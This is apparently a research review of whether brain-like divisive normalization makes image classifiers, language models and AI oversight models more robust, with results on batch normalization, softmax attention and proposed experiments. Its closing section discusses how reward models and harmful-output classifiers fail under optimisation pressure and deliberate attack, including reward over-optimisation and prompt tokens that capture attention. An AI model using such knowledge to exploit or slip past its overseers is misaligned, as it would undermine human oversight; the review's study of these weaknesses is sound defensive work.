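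Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also include a true form of gain control. Instance normalization subtracts the mean of each channel and divides by its standard deviation, separately for every image. After the large fixed shift, a small ResNet scored 38.1% with batch normalization and 84.0% with instance normalization, though instance normalization lowered clean accuracy from 91.4% to 89.4%. Normalizing by the current image can therefore protect a network against large changes in brightness, which it should remove in theory.

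Augmentation worked well here too. When Perez and Yu trained the ordinary small ResNet with random brightness and contrast changes of up to 10%, it beat the network with normalized filters and no augmentation on three of the four altered test sets. The exception was again the large fixed shift, where the augmented network reached 76.9% and the normalized one 89.5%.

Street scenes are a more practical test, because car cameras must work in fog. *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation* (Hernández-Cámara, Laparra and Malo, 2022) added divisive normalization to U-Net, a network that assigns every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. On the Cityscapes street scenes, the normalized U-Net did better than the ordinary one, and its advantage grew in bad weather. EVNet lost accuracy in fog, so the benefit of normalization in fog may depend on the task or on leaving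 out neuronal noise.

### Transformers, web-scale training and replication

None of these studies shows that divisive normalization makes a vision transformer more robust to corruption or domain shift. EVNet added its front end only to convolutional networks. In the closest experiment, Perez and Yu normalized a ResNet's filter weights rather than its activity, then fed its output to a small transformer on CIFAR-10. After the large fixed shift, the transformer scored 84.4% with the normalized ResNet and 28.7% with an ordinary one. It scored 80.6% when given the raw image instead, so most of that difference reflects how badly the ordinary ResNet handled the shift.

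The evidence is no better for models trained on web-scale data. Perez and Yu compared their network with CLIP but didn't add normalized filters to CLIP. The V1 and EVNet experiments all used models trained on ImageNet or Tiny ImageNet. A model trained on noisy images, blurred images and drawings has less to gain from a front end that helps with them. EVNet's result with PRIME is consistent with this, since its gain under corruption shrank from 2.8 points to 0.6 once ResNet50 had trained on altered images.

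Independent replication is also missing. Tiago Marques co-wrote the original VOneNet paper, both EVNet papers, and the studies by Baidya, Cirincione, Barbulescu and their colleagues. In these studies, the small gain from a V1 front end under corruption has held up across several training runs and two image sizes. Su and Kempe, who work separately from this group, re-tested the front end under attack but not under common corruptions. The segmentation and filter normalization results come from other groups, but those studies use different methods and tasks, so they don't replicate VOneNetDN's 18% gain.

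## Check whether the network's existing normalization is doing harm

Most baseline networks already contain batch normalization, so a brain-like layer that replaces it may improve robustness only because batch normalization was doing harm. Cekic and colleagues' network kept 9.2 points more accuracy under attack with divisive normalization than with batch normalization, but they don't report a version without either, so removing batch normalization could explain the gain. A V1-like front end also replaces a block that usually includes batch normalization.

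### How stored statistics go wrong

After training, batch normalization uses a stored mean and standard deviation for each channel, which are running averages over the training batches. These values may not match the statistics of later images.

Suppose a channel's activations have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training images. The normalization layer shifts them to a mean of 0, and the rectifier that follows passes about half of them. If fog halves every activation, the mean falls to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5. The layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 1, which gives a mean of −1. If the values follow a normal distribution and we ignore the learned scale and shift, only about 2% of them are positive. The next layer then receives almost nothing from this channel, although the foggy image contains the same pattern at half strength.

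This mismatch seems to matter. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) found that the distance between a network's stored statistics and the correct ones for a corruption correlates well with its error on that corruption.

Layers that compute their statistics from each image avoid the problem of outdated values. But Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (2021) point out in *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that these layers can correct only the mean and scale of the activations. If noise changes the shape of the distribution, for example by adding a few extreme values, rescaling can't restore the original shape. Divisive normalization should have the same limitation.

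### Removing batch normalization

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each cell below gives accuracy without batch normalization, then with it.

| Network | Clean | Random noise | PGD, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
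| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% → 94.5% | 83.6% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 79% → 73% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% → 93.0% | 78% → 67% | 40.3% → 28.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 69% → 58% | 20.3% → 14.9% |

Batch normalization always improved clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under noise and attack. The WideResNet without it used Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights so that a deep network can train with little or no normalization. That network still had one batch normalization layer near the output.

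The attack budget of 0.03 applied to rescaled pixel values, so it corresponds to about 4/255 on SVHN and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Removing batch normalization from a VGG network gained 12 to 17 points on CIFAR-10 at about the same budget Cekic and colleagues used, where divisive normalization gained 9.2. The attacks and networks differ, but Cekic and colleagues didn't test a version without normalization, and removing batch normalization could plausibly explain their whole gain.

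Galloway and colleagues warn that they didn't intend a formal security evaluation. Their PGD attack took 20 steps, and doubling the number of steps made little difference to a 16-layer network. But that network had batch normalization, and the networks to suspect of gradient masking are the ones without it, because they seemed more robust.

A transfer test on ImageNet addresses this suspicion more directly. Galloway and colleagues made adversarial examples on one VGG11 network and tried them on others. The unnormalized VGG11 kept 58.8% accuracy on examples made on its batch-normalized counterpart, but only 1.2% on examples made with its own gradients. The unnormalized network's gradients were therefore useful to an attacker, which is evidence against masking.

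The transfer test is weaker evidence that unnormalized networks are more robust, because the result depends on where the examples come from:

| Network under attack | Examples from VGG11 with batch normalization | Examples from VGG11 without it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 with batch normalization | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| VGG13 without it | 58.2% | 37.8% |

The unnormalized network did worse by the lower figure in each row, as did its 16- and 19-layer versions. Galloway and colleagues consider the test consistent with their white-box results, but it supports those results only when the examples come from a batch-normalized network.

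### Layer, instance and group normalization

Other kinds of normalization also reduce robustness. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) replaced batch normalization with layer, instance and group normalization, none of which stores statistics from training. The table shows some of their results under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25.

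| Network | None | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, SVHN | 63.9% | 51.2% | 45.8% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 51.3% | 39.3% | 31.4% | 42.4% | 39.4% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 30.4% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 28.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 20.3% |

The version without normalization was the most robust in all seven combinations of network and dataset tested. Divisive normalization wasn't among the methods tested, but it is closely related to them, so a designer shouldn't assume it is an exception. But removing normalization isn't a defence. At an L-infinity budget of 1/255, the unnormalized ResNet50 kept only 2.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.5% for the batch-normalized one.

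On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a VGG16 with any of these layers did worse under noise than one without, but better in fog and at low contrast. Galloway and colleagues also found worse performance under noise, but their contrast results were mixed, with batch normalization lowering accuracy at low contrast by 4.4 points in VGG8 and raising it by 4.9 in WideResNet.

### Non-robust features

Benz and colleagues explain these results by the kind of features that normalized networks learn. A feature here is any function $f$ of the image whose value helps to predict the label. With two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is robust if it still predicts the label after the worst change $\delta$ within the budget $\Delta$:

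$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images but fails this test. It could be a faint texture that occurs mostly in pictures of cats and that an attacker can add or erase without visibly changing the image. Benz and colleagues propose that normalization makes a network rely more on such features, which raises its accuracy on clean images and lowers its accuracy under attack.

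They tested this by training networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with different features. When only non-robust features predicted the labels, a ResNet18 without batch normalization stayed at chance accuracy (10%), while one with it began to learn after about 25 passes through the data. In another version, robust and non-robust features pointed to different classes. The batch-normalized network first followed the robust features, peaking at about 80% agreement, then largely switched to the non-robust ones. The unnormalized network followed the robust features throughout.

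Normalization may reduce robustness simply because it helps networks learn faster, and any network may rely more on non-robust features the longer it trains. Benz and colleagues accept that better optimization is probably the cause. But clean accuracy alone doesn't predict the loss of robustness. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 with layer normalization was 10.6 points less accurate under attack than one without normalization, even though their clean accuracy was almost the same (71.1% with it and 71.6% without).

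In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) suggest instead that an attack makes the stored statistics wrong by shifting the activations. When they replaced those statistics with the attacked batch's own, a ResNet20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, but its clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

This can't be the full explanation, because layer, instance and group normalization have no stored statistics. It might still contribute, since layer normalization was more robust than batch normalization in five of Benz and colleagues' seven comparisons. The experiment is also open to doubt, because Awais and colleagues don't say whether the attack's gradient passed through the new statistics. If it didn't, they tested the modified network only on adversarial examples made for the original one.

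Batch normalization seems to do less harm in adversarially trained networks. Benz and colleagues found that it made no difference to robust accuracy when a network was trained only on adversarial examples.

### Re-estimating the statistics

Outdated statistics are easy to fix under ordinary corruption. The tester runs some unlabelled corrupted images through the network, computes each channel's mean and variance, and replaces the stored values with these, without changing the weights.

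Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, re-estimated the normalization statistics from 32 images per corruption and severity. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%. The accuracy of a ResNet50 trained with two strong augmentation methods rose from 58.1% to 63.3%, so re-estimation adds to the benefit of augmentation. EVNet's front end gained about 3 points over a ResNet50 with stored statistics, but the two gains aren't strictly comparable because re-estimation uses other images with the same corruption, while EVNet processes each image alone.

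With few images, the new statistics are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the stored ones:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the stored mean, $\mu_t$ is the mean over $n$ test images, and $N$ sets how much weight the stored value gets. The variance uses the same formula. With $N=16$ and $n=8$, the test images get a third of the weight. Even a single test image lowered ResNet50's mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%, and using all the images for each corruption lowered it to 62.2%.

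Re-estimating the normalization statistics helps most near the input. In a ResNet50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Benz and colleagues raised accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7% by re-estimating only the first third of the layers, slightly more than by re-estimating all of them. Re-estimating only the last third raised accuracy by half a point. The stored statistics therefore reduce accuracy most in the early layers, where a brain-like front end goes, so a front end could improve accuracy just by replacing an early batch normalization layer.

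Re-estimation does not improve accuracy on every corruption. In a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 at medium severity, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 33.4% to 62.3% but lowered it under brightness changes from 90.4% to 82.6%. Accuracy fell mostly on corruptions that the network already handled well.

Re-estimating the statistics doesn't clearly help against attacks either. Benz and colleagues report, without giving figures, that doing so on adversarial examples reduced robustness, which contradicts Awais and colleagues' result. Running PGD on whole batches, with the gradient passing through the mean and variance, would be a better test of both claims.

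### When the repair fails

Re-estimation depends on the images in a batch sharing the same shift. If half the images in the earlier fog example are clear and the other half foggy, the channel's overall mean is 1.5, which is too low for the clear images and too high for the foggy ones. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, re-estimation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Group normalization did better, with an error of 57.3%.

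A batch with an unusual mix of classes causes a similar problem. If every image shows a zebra, the layer subtracts the strong response to stripes as if it were a shift. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) confirms that images arriving in blocks of one class substantially alter the batch statistics.

Statistics computed from small batches are also unreliable. *DELTA* (2023) reports that they fluctuated widely on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and were inaccurate in most batches. Averaging over successive batches makes the statistics steadier but can delay the response to a new shift. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) reports that networks that update their statistics during use need many consecutive batches to adjust when the corruption changes.

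In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a method that re-estimates the normalization statistics and adjusts each layer's learned scale and shift to make predictions more confident. It worked badly on a batch-normalized ResNet50 with fewer than eight images per batch. Networks with group or layer normalization were more stable, but under severe corruption they sometimes ended up giving every image the same label.

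The repair can also reduce accuracy on familiar images. Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, trained ResNets on one domain after another and let them adapt to unlabelled images from the next. Accuracy on the new domain rose from 30.4% to 56.4%, averaged over six benchmarks, but accuracy on the domain just learned fell by 27.5 points. Most of this loss came from the shared normalization statistics, since it shrank to 0.6 points when each test batch came from one domain and supplied its own statistics.

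Schneider and colleagues found that re-estimation didn't help a network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images before ImageNet, and that it made a larger one slightly worse. Re-estimation also creates a new way to attack a network, because every image in a batch affects the statistics. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) warns that someone who tampers with a few images can change the predictions for the others.

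### The comparison a fair study needs

To credit a gain to a brain-like layer, a study should train the same network in three forms and test one of them twice:

| Version | What comparing it with the brain-like layer shows |
|---|---|
| No normalization | whether the gain comes only from removing the standard layer |
| Standard layer, stored statistics | how much the layer improves on the usual baseline |
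| Standard layer, re-estimated statistics | whether a repair without retraining works as well |
| Brain-like layer | |

Schneider and colleagues come closest to this design. They trained three sizes of ResNet and measured mCE on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Normalization | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, stored statistics | 76.7% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| None (Fixup) | 72.0% | 68.2% | 67.6% |
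| Group | 72.4% | 67.6% | 65.4% |
| Batch, re-estimated statistics | 62.2% | 59.1% | 58.0% |

The Fixup and batch-normalized ResNet-50s had almost the same error on clean images, 24.2% and 23.9%, so comparing them is reasonably fair. Removing batch normalization helped a little, and correcting its statistics helped much more. Schneider and colleagues conclude that batch normalization isn't what makes networks vulnerable to corruption. A brain-like layer that lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 4 points would beat the usual baseline without showing any advantage over having no normalization. Their experiment didn't include a brain-like layer or adversarial attacks.

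Comparing networks with and without normalization requires matched training settings, because other settings can affect robustness more than normalization does. Galloway and colleagues trained small networks on enlarged handwritten digits with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under attack, the batch-normalized network scored 8.6% without weight decay and 66.2% with it. The unnormalized network scored 53.2% without it and 87.9% with it. If only one of the networks in a study had weight decay, researchers could easily mistake its effect for that of normalization.

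The learning rate is harder to match, because unnormalized networks often fail to train at the high rates that batch normalization allows. A study could use one rate at which every version trains, then repeat the comparison with each version's best rate. It should also report clean accuracy and use several random seeds.

The re-estimated version needs testing on single images, on batches with one corruption and on mixed batches, because its advantage may hold only for batches with one corruption. If the network with the brain-like layer also has batch normalization in later layers, as EVNet does, the tester should re-estimate those statistics too. Under attack, the statistics should either stay fixed at values from clean images or be part of the computation that the attacker differentiates.

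Some of this work may not require new training. If Miller et al.'s AlexNets, with and without a divisive layer, still exist, someone could test them on ImageNet-C and re-estimate the normalization statistics in those that use batch normalization.

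## Test whether the idea carries over to language models

Language models already contain something close to gain control. Practically all transformer-based large language models use layer normalization or the similar RMS normalization (Heimersheim, 2024, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*). The question is therefore whether a more brain-like version, with a different pool or a larger constant, would make them more robust. There seems to be no published test of this, so the evidence below is indirect.

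### How close the existing layers come

*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots the inputs and outputs of layer normalization in three trained transformers, one each for image recognition, speech and image generation. For any one token the plot is a straight line, because the layer subtracts one number from the token's activations and divides the result by another. The line is flatter for tokens whose activations vary more. In the deeper layers, the lines for all tokens together form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the activations fall in its nearly straight middle, and the layer squashes the extreme ones. Zhu and colleagues compare this squashing to the way biological neurons saturate.

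The pool is much less like the cortex's, because it weights every activation in a token's vector equally, with no learned neighbourhood. The constant is also tiny, about $10^{-5}$ in the version of layer normalization that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. A designer can't simply switch to a local pool, because the order of the activations in a token's vector is arbitrary unless training gives it a meaning, whereas neighbouring positions in an image show related things.

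### Softmax and the pool an attacker can join

Attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens, contains another division by a pooled sum. The model computes a score $s_j$ for each token it can see and mixes information from those tokens with the weights

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

This function, the softmax, is the cortical formula with drives $D_j=e^{s_j}$, an exponent of 1 and no constant. Multiplying every score by the same number is equivalent to using that number as the exponent. Scores of (2, 1) give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and doubling the scores gives 0.88 and 0.12.

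Without a constant in the divisor, the weights always add up to 1, so scores of (−5, −6) also give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, even if neither token is relevant. With a constant of 1, the weights would be 0.007 and 0.002, so both tokens could have little effect on the output.

Someone who writes part of the prompt can add tokens to this pool. If a third token with a score of 5 joins the tokens with scores of 2 and 1, it receives 94% of the attention, and the first token's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.05. Adding a constant of 1 to the denominator would hardly change this. In an image network the pool has a fixed number of units, so an attacker can change their activity but can't add more of them.

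Softmax also normalizes the attention weights but not the vectors they mix. If all those vectors double in length, the result doubles too, so softmax doesn't provide gain control over the information that attention carries.

A language model uses softmax again at the end, to turn scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (Varma, 2026) proposes that the brain could choose between words by divisive normalization. This model of the brain is speculative, and we can't infer from the mathematical similarity between divisive normalization and softmax whether either operation resists attack.

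### Why the argument from vision doesn't transfer

A photograph of a cat at half contrast still shows a cat, and gain control can compensate for the lower contrast. Text has no contrast or brightness. A language model looks up a fixed vector for each token, so its input never includes a scaled-down vector for "cat" that normalization could correct. A typo replaces some tokens with others, which changes the direction of the vectors as well as their length, and RMS normalization removes only changes in length.

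Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't change a letter by a small fraction the way they can change a pixel by 1/255. *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (2024) sorts text attacks by whether they alter characters, words or sentences. The size of such a change is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one short word, and a good model should respond very differently to them. Lower sensitivity is therefore a less obvious goal for text than for images, where a small change to pixel values almost never alters the right answer.

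*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) suggests that normalization makes language models more robust to changes in their input. Its theory links shorter internal vectors to robustness, and normalization constrains the length of those vectors. The paper offers this argument as intuition and leaves the proof to later work. The argument also omits that normalization lengthens short vectors as well as shortening long ones.

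Typos and odd formatting may still affect language models as fog affects image models, by shifting the average values of internal features. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied prompts with typos, unusual layouts, added markup and invisible characters. Over many of these random changes, the average value of many internal features differed from its value on the clean prompt. Subtracting a correction from the model's output scores raised accuracy on some tasks, though not in every case. This correction is closer to re-estimating batch statistics than to gain control, because it corrects an average shift over many prompts, while layer and RMS normalization use only one token's activations.

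### Divisive normalization in recurrent language models

The most direct evidence on divisive normalization in language models concerns prediction. Ren and colleagues tested it in recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and were common before transformers. One type of recurrent network, the LSTM, has gates that control what it remembers. The researchers trained on about 42,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity on held-out sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

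| Normalization | LSTM | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.7 | 149.4 | 147.6 |
| Layer | 119.2 | 154.3 | 149.1 |
| Layer, larger constant | 102.5 | 133.8 | 118.8 |
| Divisive, larger constant | 103.7 | 132.1 | 118.8 |
| Divisive, larger constant and sparsity penalty | 102.2 | 123.7 | 117.9 |

The larger constant lowered perplexity by 17 to 30. Replacing the whole-layer pool with a local one then changed perplexity by less than 2 in either direction. The local pool covered 30 units on each side in the LSTM and 60 in the other networks. Because the order of the units was arbitrary at the start of training, this wasn't a strong test of a meaningful neighbourhood. Some of the LSTM's gain may also come from moving the normalization elsewhere in the network, which Ren and colleagues did for the divisive version and found helpful.

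The test sentences were undamaged and came from the same collection as the training sentences, so these results don't measure robustness. But they suggest that the constant is worth testing separately, since current transformers still use layer normalization's pool and its tiny constant.

### RMS and layer normalization on unfamiliar logic problems

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, compared the two standard normalization layers under a kind of distribution shift. They trained small eight-layer transformers to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, then tested them on problems from a different generator. Each model was tested both answering directly and writing out the steps first. Guessing would score about 50%.

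| Test | Layer normalization | RMS normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with feed-forward blocks | 79.9% | 92.5% |
| Direct answer, without them | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Written steps, with feed-forward blocks | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Written steps, without them | 96.9% | 96.8% |

RMS normalization scored clearly higher in one comparison, and the other three were nearly ties. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs for that one comparison, and what seems to be the same setup as the 92.5% model scored 86.7% in another of its experiments. So at least some of the 12.6-point gap is probably due to chance.

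Weight decay on the normalization layers' own parameters mattered far more than the choice of normalization. Without it, every model stayed close to chance. A comparison that changed both at once could not isolate the effect of the normalization.

### Transformers without normalization

If a transformer works as well without normalization, researchers can compare robustness with and without it. Zhu and colleagues replaced each normalization layer with a function they call Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

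$$\operatorname{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The parameters $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned during training. DyT keeps the saturation of gain control but has no pool, because it acts on each activation separately. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models of four sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens. At every size, the average score on 15 tasks was the same with DyT as with RMS normalization, and the training loss was within 0.01. A later function of the same type, from *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), did better than both DyT and the standard layers on images, speech and DNA. Pooling therefore doesn't seem necessary for good performance on standard benchmarks.

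DyT also limits how much a layer can amplify a perturbation, because its slope never exceeds $\alpha\gamma$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$, the layer at least halves every small change, while RMS normalization can amplify changes to vectors with small norms. This limit doesn't make the whole network more robust, because later weights can grow to compensate.

Like the saturated sigmoids, DyT could mask gradients. $\tanh(\alpha x)$ rounds to exactly 1 when $\alpha x$ is above about 9 in 32-bit arithmetic, or above about 3.5 in bfloat16, a less precise format common in training. An attack on a DyT model should run in 32-bit arithmetic and count the zeros in the gradient.

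*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) comes closest to a robustness test of DyT in language models. Verma trained GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia text and tested some of them on other text without retraining. The table shows how DyT changed the loss of a 64-million-parameter model, so a negative number means DyT did better.

| Training data | Wikipedia text | Text from the wider web |
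|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | −27.3% | −19.5% |
| 118 million tokens | +18.8% | +7.9% |

DyT helped when training data was scarce, apparently by preventing the model from memorising it, but hurt when there was more data. The percentage differences were smaller on web text, but this isn't good evidence that DyT handles the shift better, because the same gap in loss would be a smaller percentage if both models had a higher loss there.

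Verma also tested the models trained on 118 million tokens on predicting the last word of narrative passages. At 64 million parameters, the layer-normalized model was right 4.33% of the time and the DyT model 0.20%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 4.00% and 1.67%. On pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the gap between the two types of model was 6 points at the smallest size and 0.6 points at 354 million parameters.

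The DyT models were already worse on familiar text, so they would probably have done worse on these tests even if DyT had no effect on robustness. To compare internal activity, Verma saved layer-normalized models from earlier in training, when their loss matched that of the DyT models. Running the last-word test on those would be a fairer comparison. All of Verma's models were also undertrained, with fewer than 2 training tokens per parameter, where about 20 is standard. This may be why DyT did worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' larger experiment.

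### When normalization discards the answer

Gain control can do harm when the strength of a signal matters. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained transformers to read examples of a polynomial's values and predict the next one. The coefficients lay between −1 and 1 in training. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 on that range, 0.62 on a range three times as wide and 27 on one ten times as wide. Ordinary least squares solves all of these straight-line problems exactly.

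The layer normalization just before the output puts a ceiling on the model's predictions. Whatever vector $\mathbf z$ it receives, the length of its output satisfies

$$\lVert\operatorname{LN}(\mathbf z)\rVert\le\sqrt d\,\max_i|\gamma_i|+\lVert\boldsymbol\beta\rVert$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\boldsymbol\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. A model that reads its prediction from this vector can't produce arbitrarily large numbers. But Naim and colleagues also trained a model without the final normalization, and its error still rose sharply on wider ranges. They found that attention concentrated on a few of the examples, which is a separate problem. The ceiling probably matters less for ordinary text, where the model only has to rank possible tokens, but it could matter for a model that outputs an open-ended number.

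### Related changes that researchers have tested

Some changes to a transformer's internal processing have improved robustness, though none is divisive normalization. In vision, *Dynamic Token Normalization Improves Vision Transformers* (2021) changed how the model computes each token's mean and variance. Compared with layer normalization, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.5 points in one model and 3.0 in another, and lowered mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by 2.2 and 3.9 points.

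In language models, the closest method to gain control is probably feedback control. *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) added it to already trained models. Robustness to adversarial examples improved by nearly 10% on average in standard models and by about 5% in models with adversarial training. Because the method applies a correction as the model runs, the improvement has to be tested against attacks that account for that correction before we can trust it.

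In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) constrained the feed-forward layers so that raising an input can never lower an output. The success rate of attacks fell from about 69% to 19%, while summaries got only slightly worse. A better attack might succeed more often, but the experiment shows that changing one type of layer can greatly reduce the measured success of attacks on text models.

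### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would train the same transformer several times on the same data, changing only the normalization:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| RMS, usual constant | the baseline |
| RMS, constant about as large as typical activations | whether the constant alone helps |
| Fixed local pools, same large constant | whether smaller pools help |
| Learned pools, same large constant | whether a learned neighbourhood helps |
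| DyT | whether saturation works without a pool |

If the learned pools did no better than the larger constant, they would not be worth building. If DyT did as well as the learned pools, the benefit would come from saturation rather than division.

The models can be small. One with 124 million parameters needs about 2.5 billion training tokens at the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Each version needs several random seeds, because two of Verma's six LLaMA-style DyT runs failed to train. The comparison should also include checkpoints with equal loss on clean text, so that better language modeling isn't mistaken for robustness.

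For typos and formatting changes, a good starting point is the setup Zhou and colleagues used, with 200 examples per task and 200 altered prompts per example. They kept only tasks on which the alterations lowered accuracy by more than 1%. A tester comparing normalizations should choose the tasks in advance, because selecting tasks on which one version does badly would make that version look worse than it is. If the test includes paraphrases, a person should check that they keep the original meaning. For domain shift, the tester can train a classifier on one kind of text and test it on another. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) combined domain transfer with white-box and black-box attacks to test label smoothing, a training method that researchers had earlier studied in vision.

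The adaptive attack needs more care on text than PGD does on images. The attacker can use the gradient to rank possible token replacements, run the model on the most promising ones, keep the most harmful and repeat. But the gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one, so the ranking may be poor even without gradient masking. The attack should therefore also include a gradient-free search and adversarial examples transferred from the other versions of the model. Every version should be attacked with the same limit on edited words and the same number of attempts, and the comparison should include an adversarially trained model as a reference.

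A pilot with GPT-2 would take less compute because it would need little or no new training. Heimersheim gradually removed GPT-2's layer normalization during fine-tuning, and the loss on two large text collections stayed within 0.05 of the original's. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extended the method to GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family. The pilot would test how these models handle typos and attacks, compared with copies that had the same fine-tuning but kept their normalization. It would measure only the effect of normalization while a model is in use, because all of these models were pretrained with normalization.

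## Decide whether to rely on it in a model that oversees other AI systems

An oversight model scores, classifies or monitors the behaviour of another AI system. One common kind is the reward model, which reads a question and an answer and returns a number. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use the standard form, in which the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$:

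$$\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))}}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $R$ is the reward model's score.

Another kind is a classifier that flags harmful output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It reads each answer together with the question while the language model is still writing. Some developers also use this kind of model in training. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge model inspects code that has passed its tests, and code it classifies as cheating earns no reward.

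No published oversight model seems to use brain-like normalization, so a designer has to reason from results on image classifiers and research on how oversight models fail.

### Three pressures

Ordinary distribution shift happens when inputs change for reasons unrelated to the oversight model, such as when conversations get longer or a camera lens gets dirty. Optimisation happens when another model trains on the oversight model's scores and drifts towards whatever scores well, including outputs that the oversight model mistakenly scores highly. In a deliberate attack, a person looks for those mistakes.

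| Pressure | What finds the errors | Evidence for brain-like designs |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | chance | small gains on corrupted images, none shown for text |
| Optimisation against the score | the training algorithm | none |
| Deliberate attack | a person | gains on images at very small budgets, mostly from noise and filters |

The gains under image corruption matter for an oversight model that reads camera images or screenshots, but they are modest, and EVNet's gains mostly disappeared once the network had trained on altered images. Screenshots also go wrong in other ways. *AgentHijack* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer, changes the screen resolution, adds marks to the interface and minimises windows. Only the change in resolution resembles anything in ImageNet-C.

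Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for a model that flags an input when its score crosses a threshold. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models under 19 image corruptions. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities the models assigned to their answers less reliable. A designer who tests a front end in an image overseer should therefore measure missed detections and false alarms at the threshold the overseer will use.

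Nothing comparable exists for text, where the shifts are different. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Classifiers trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Gain control seems unlikely to fix this, since a long conversation isn't a stronger or weaker version of a short one.

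### Training against the score

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimising against a second reward model that imitated it. The gold reward rose at first as the trained model moved away from its starting point, then declined.

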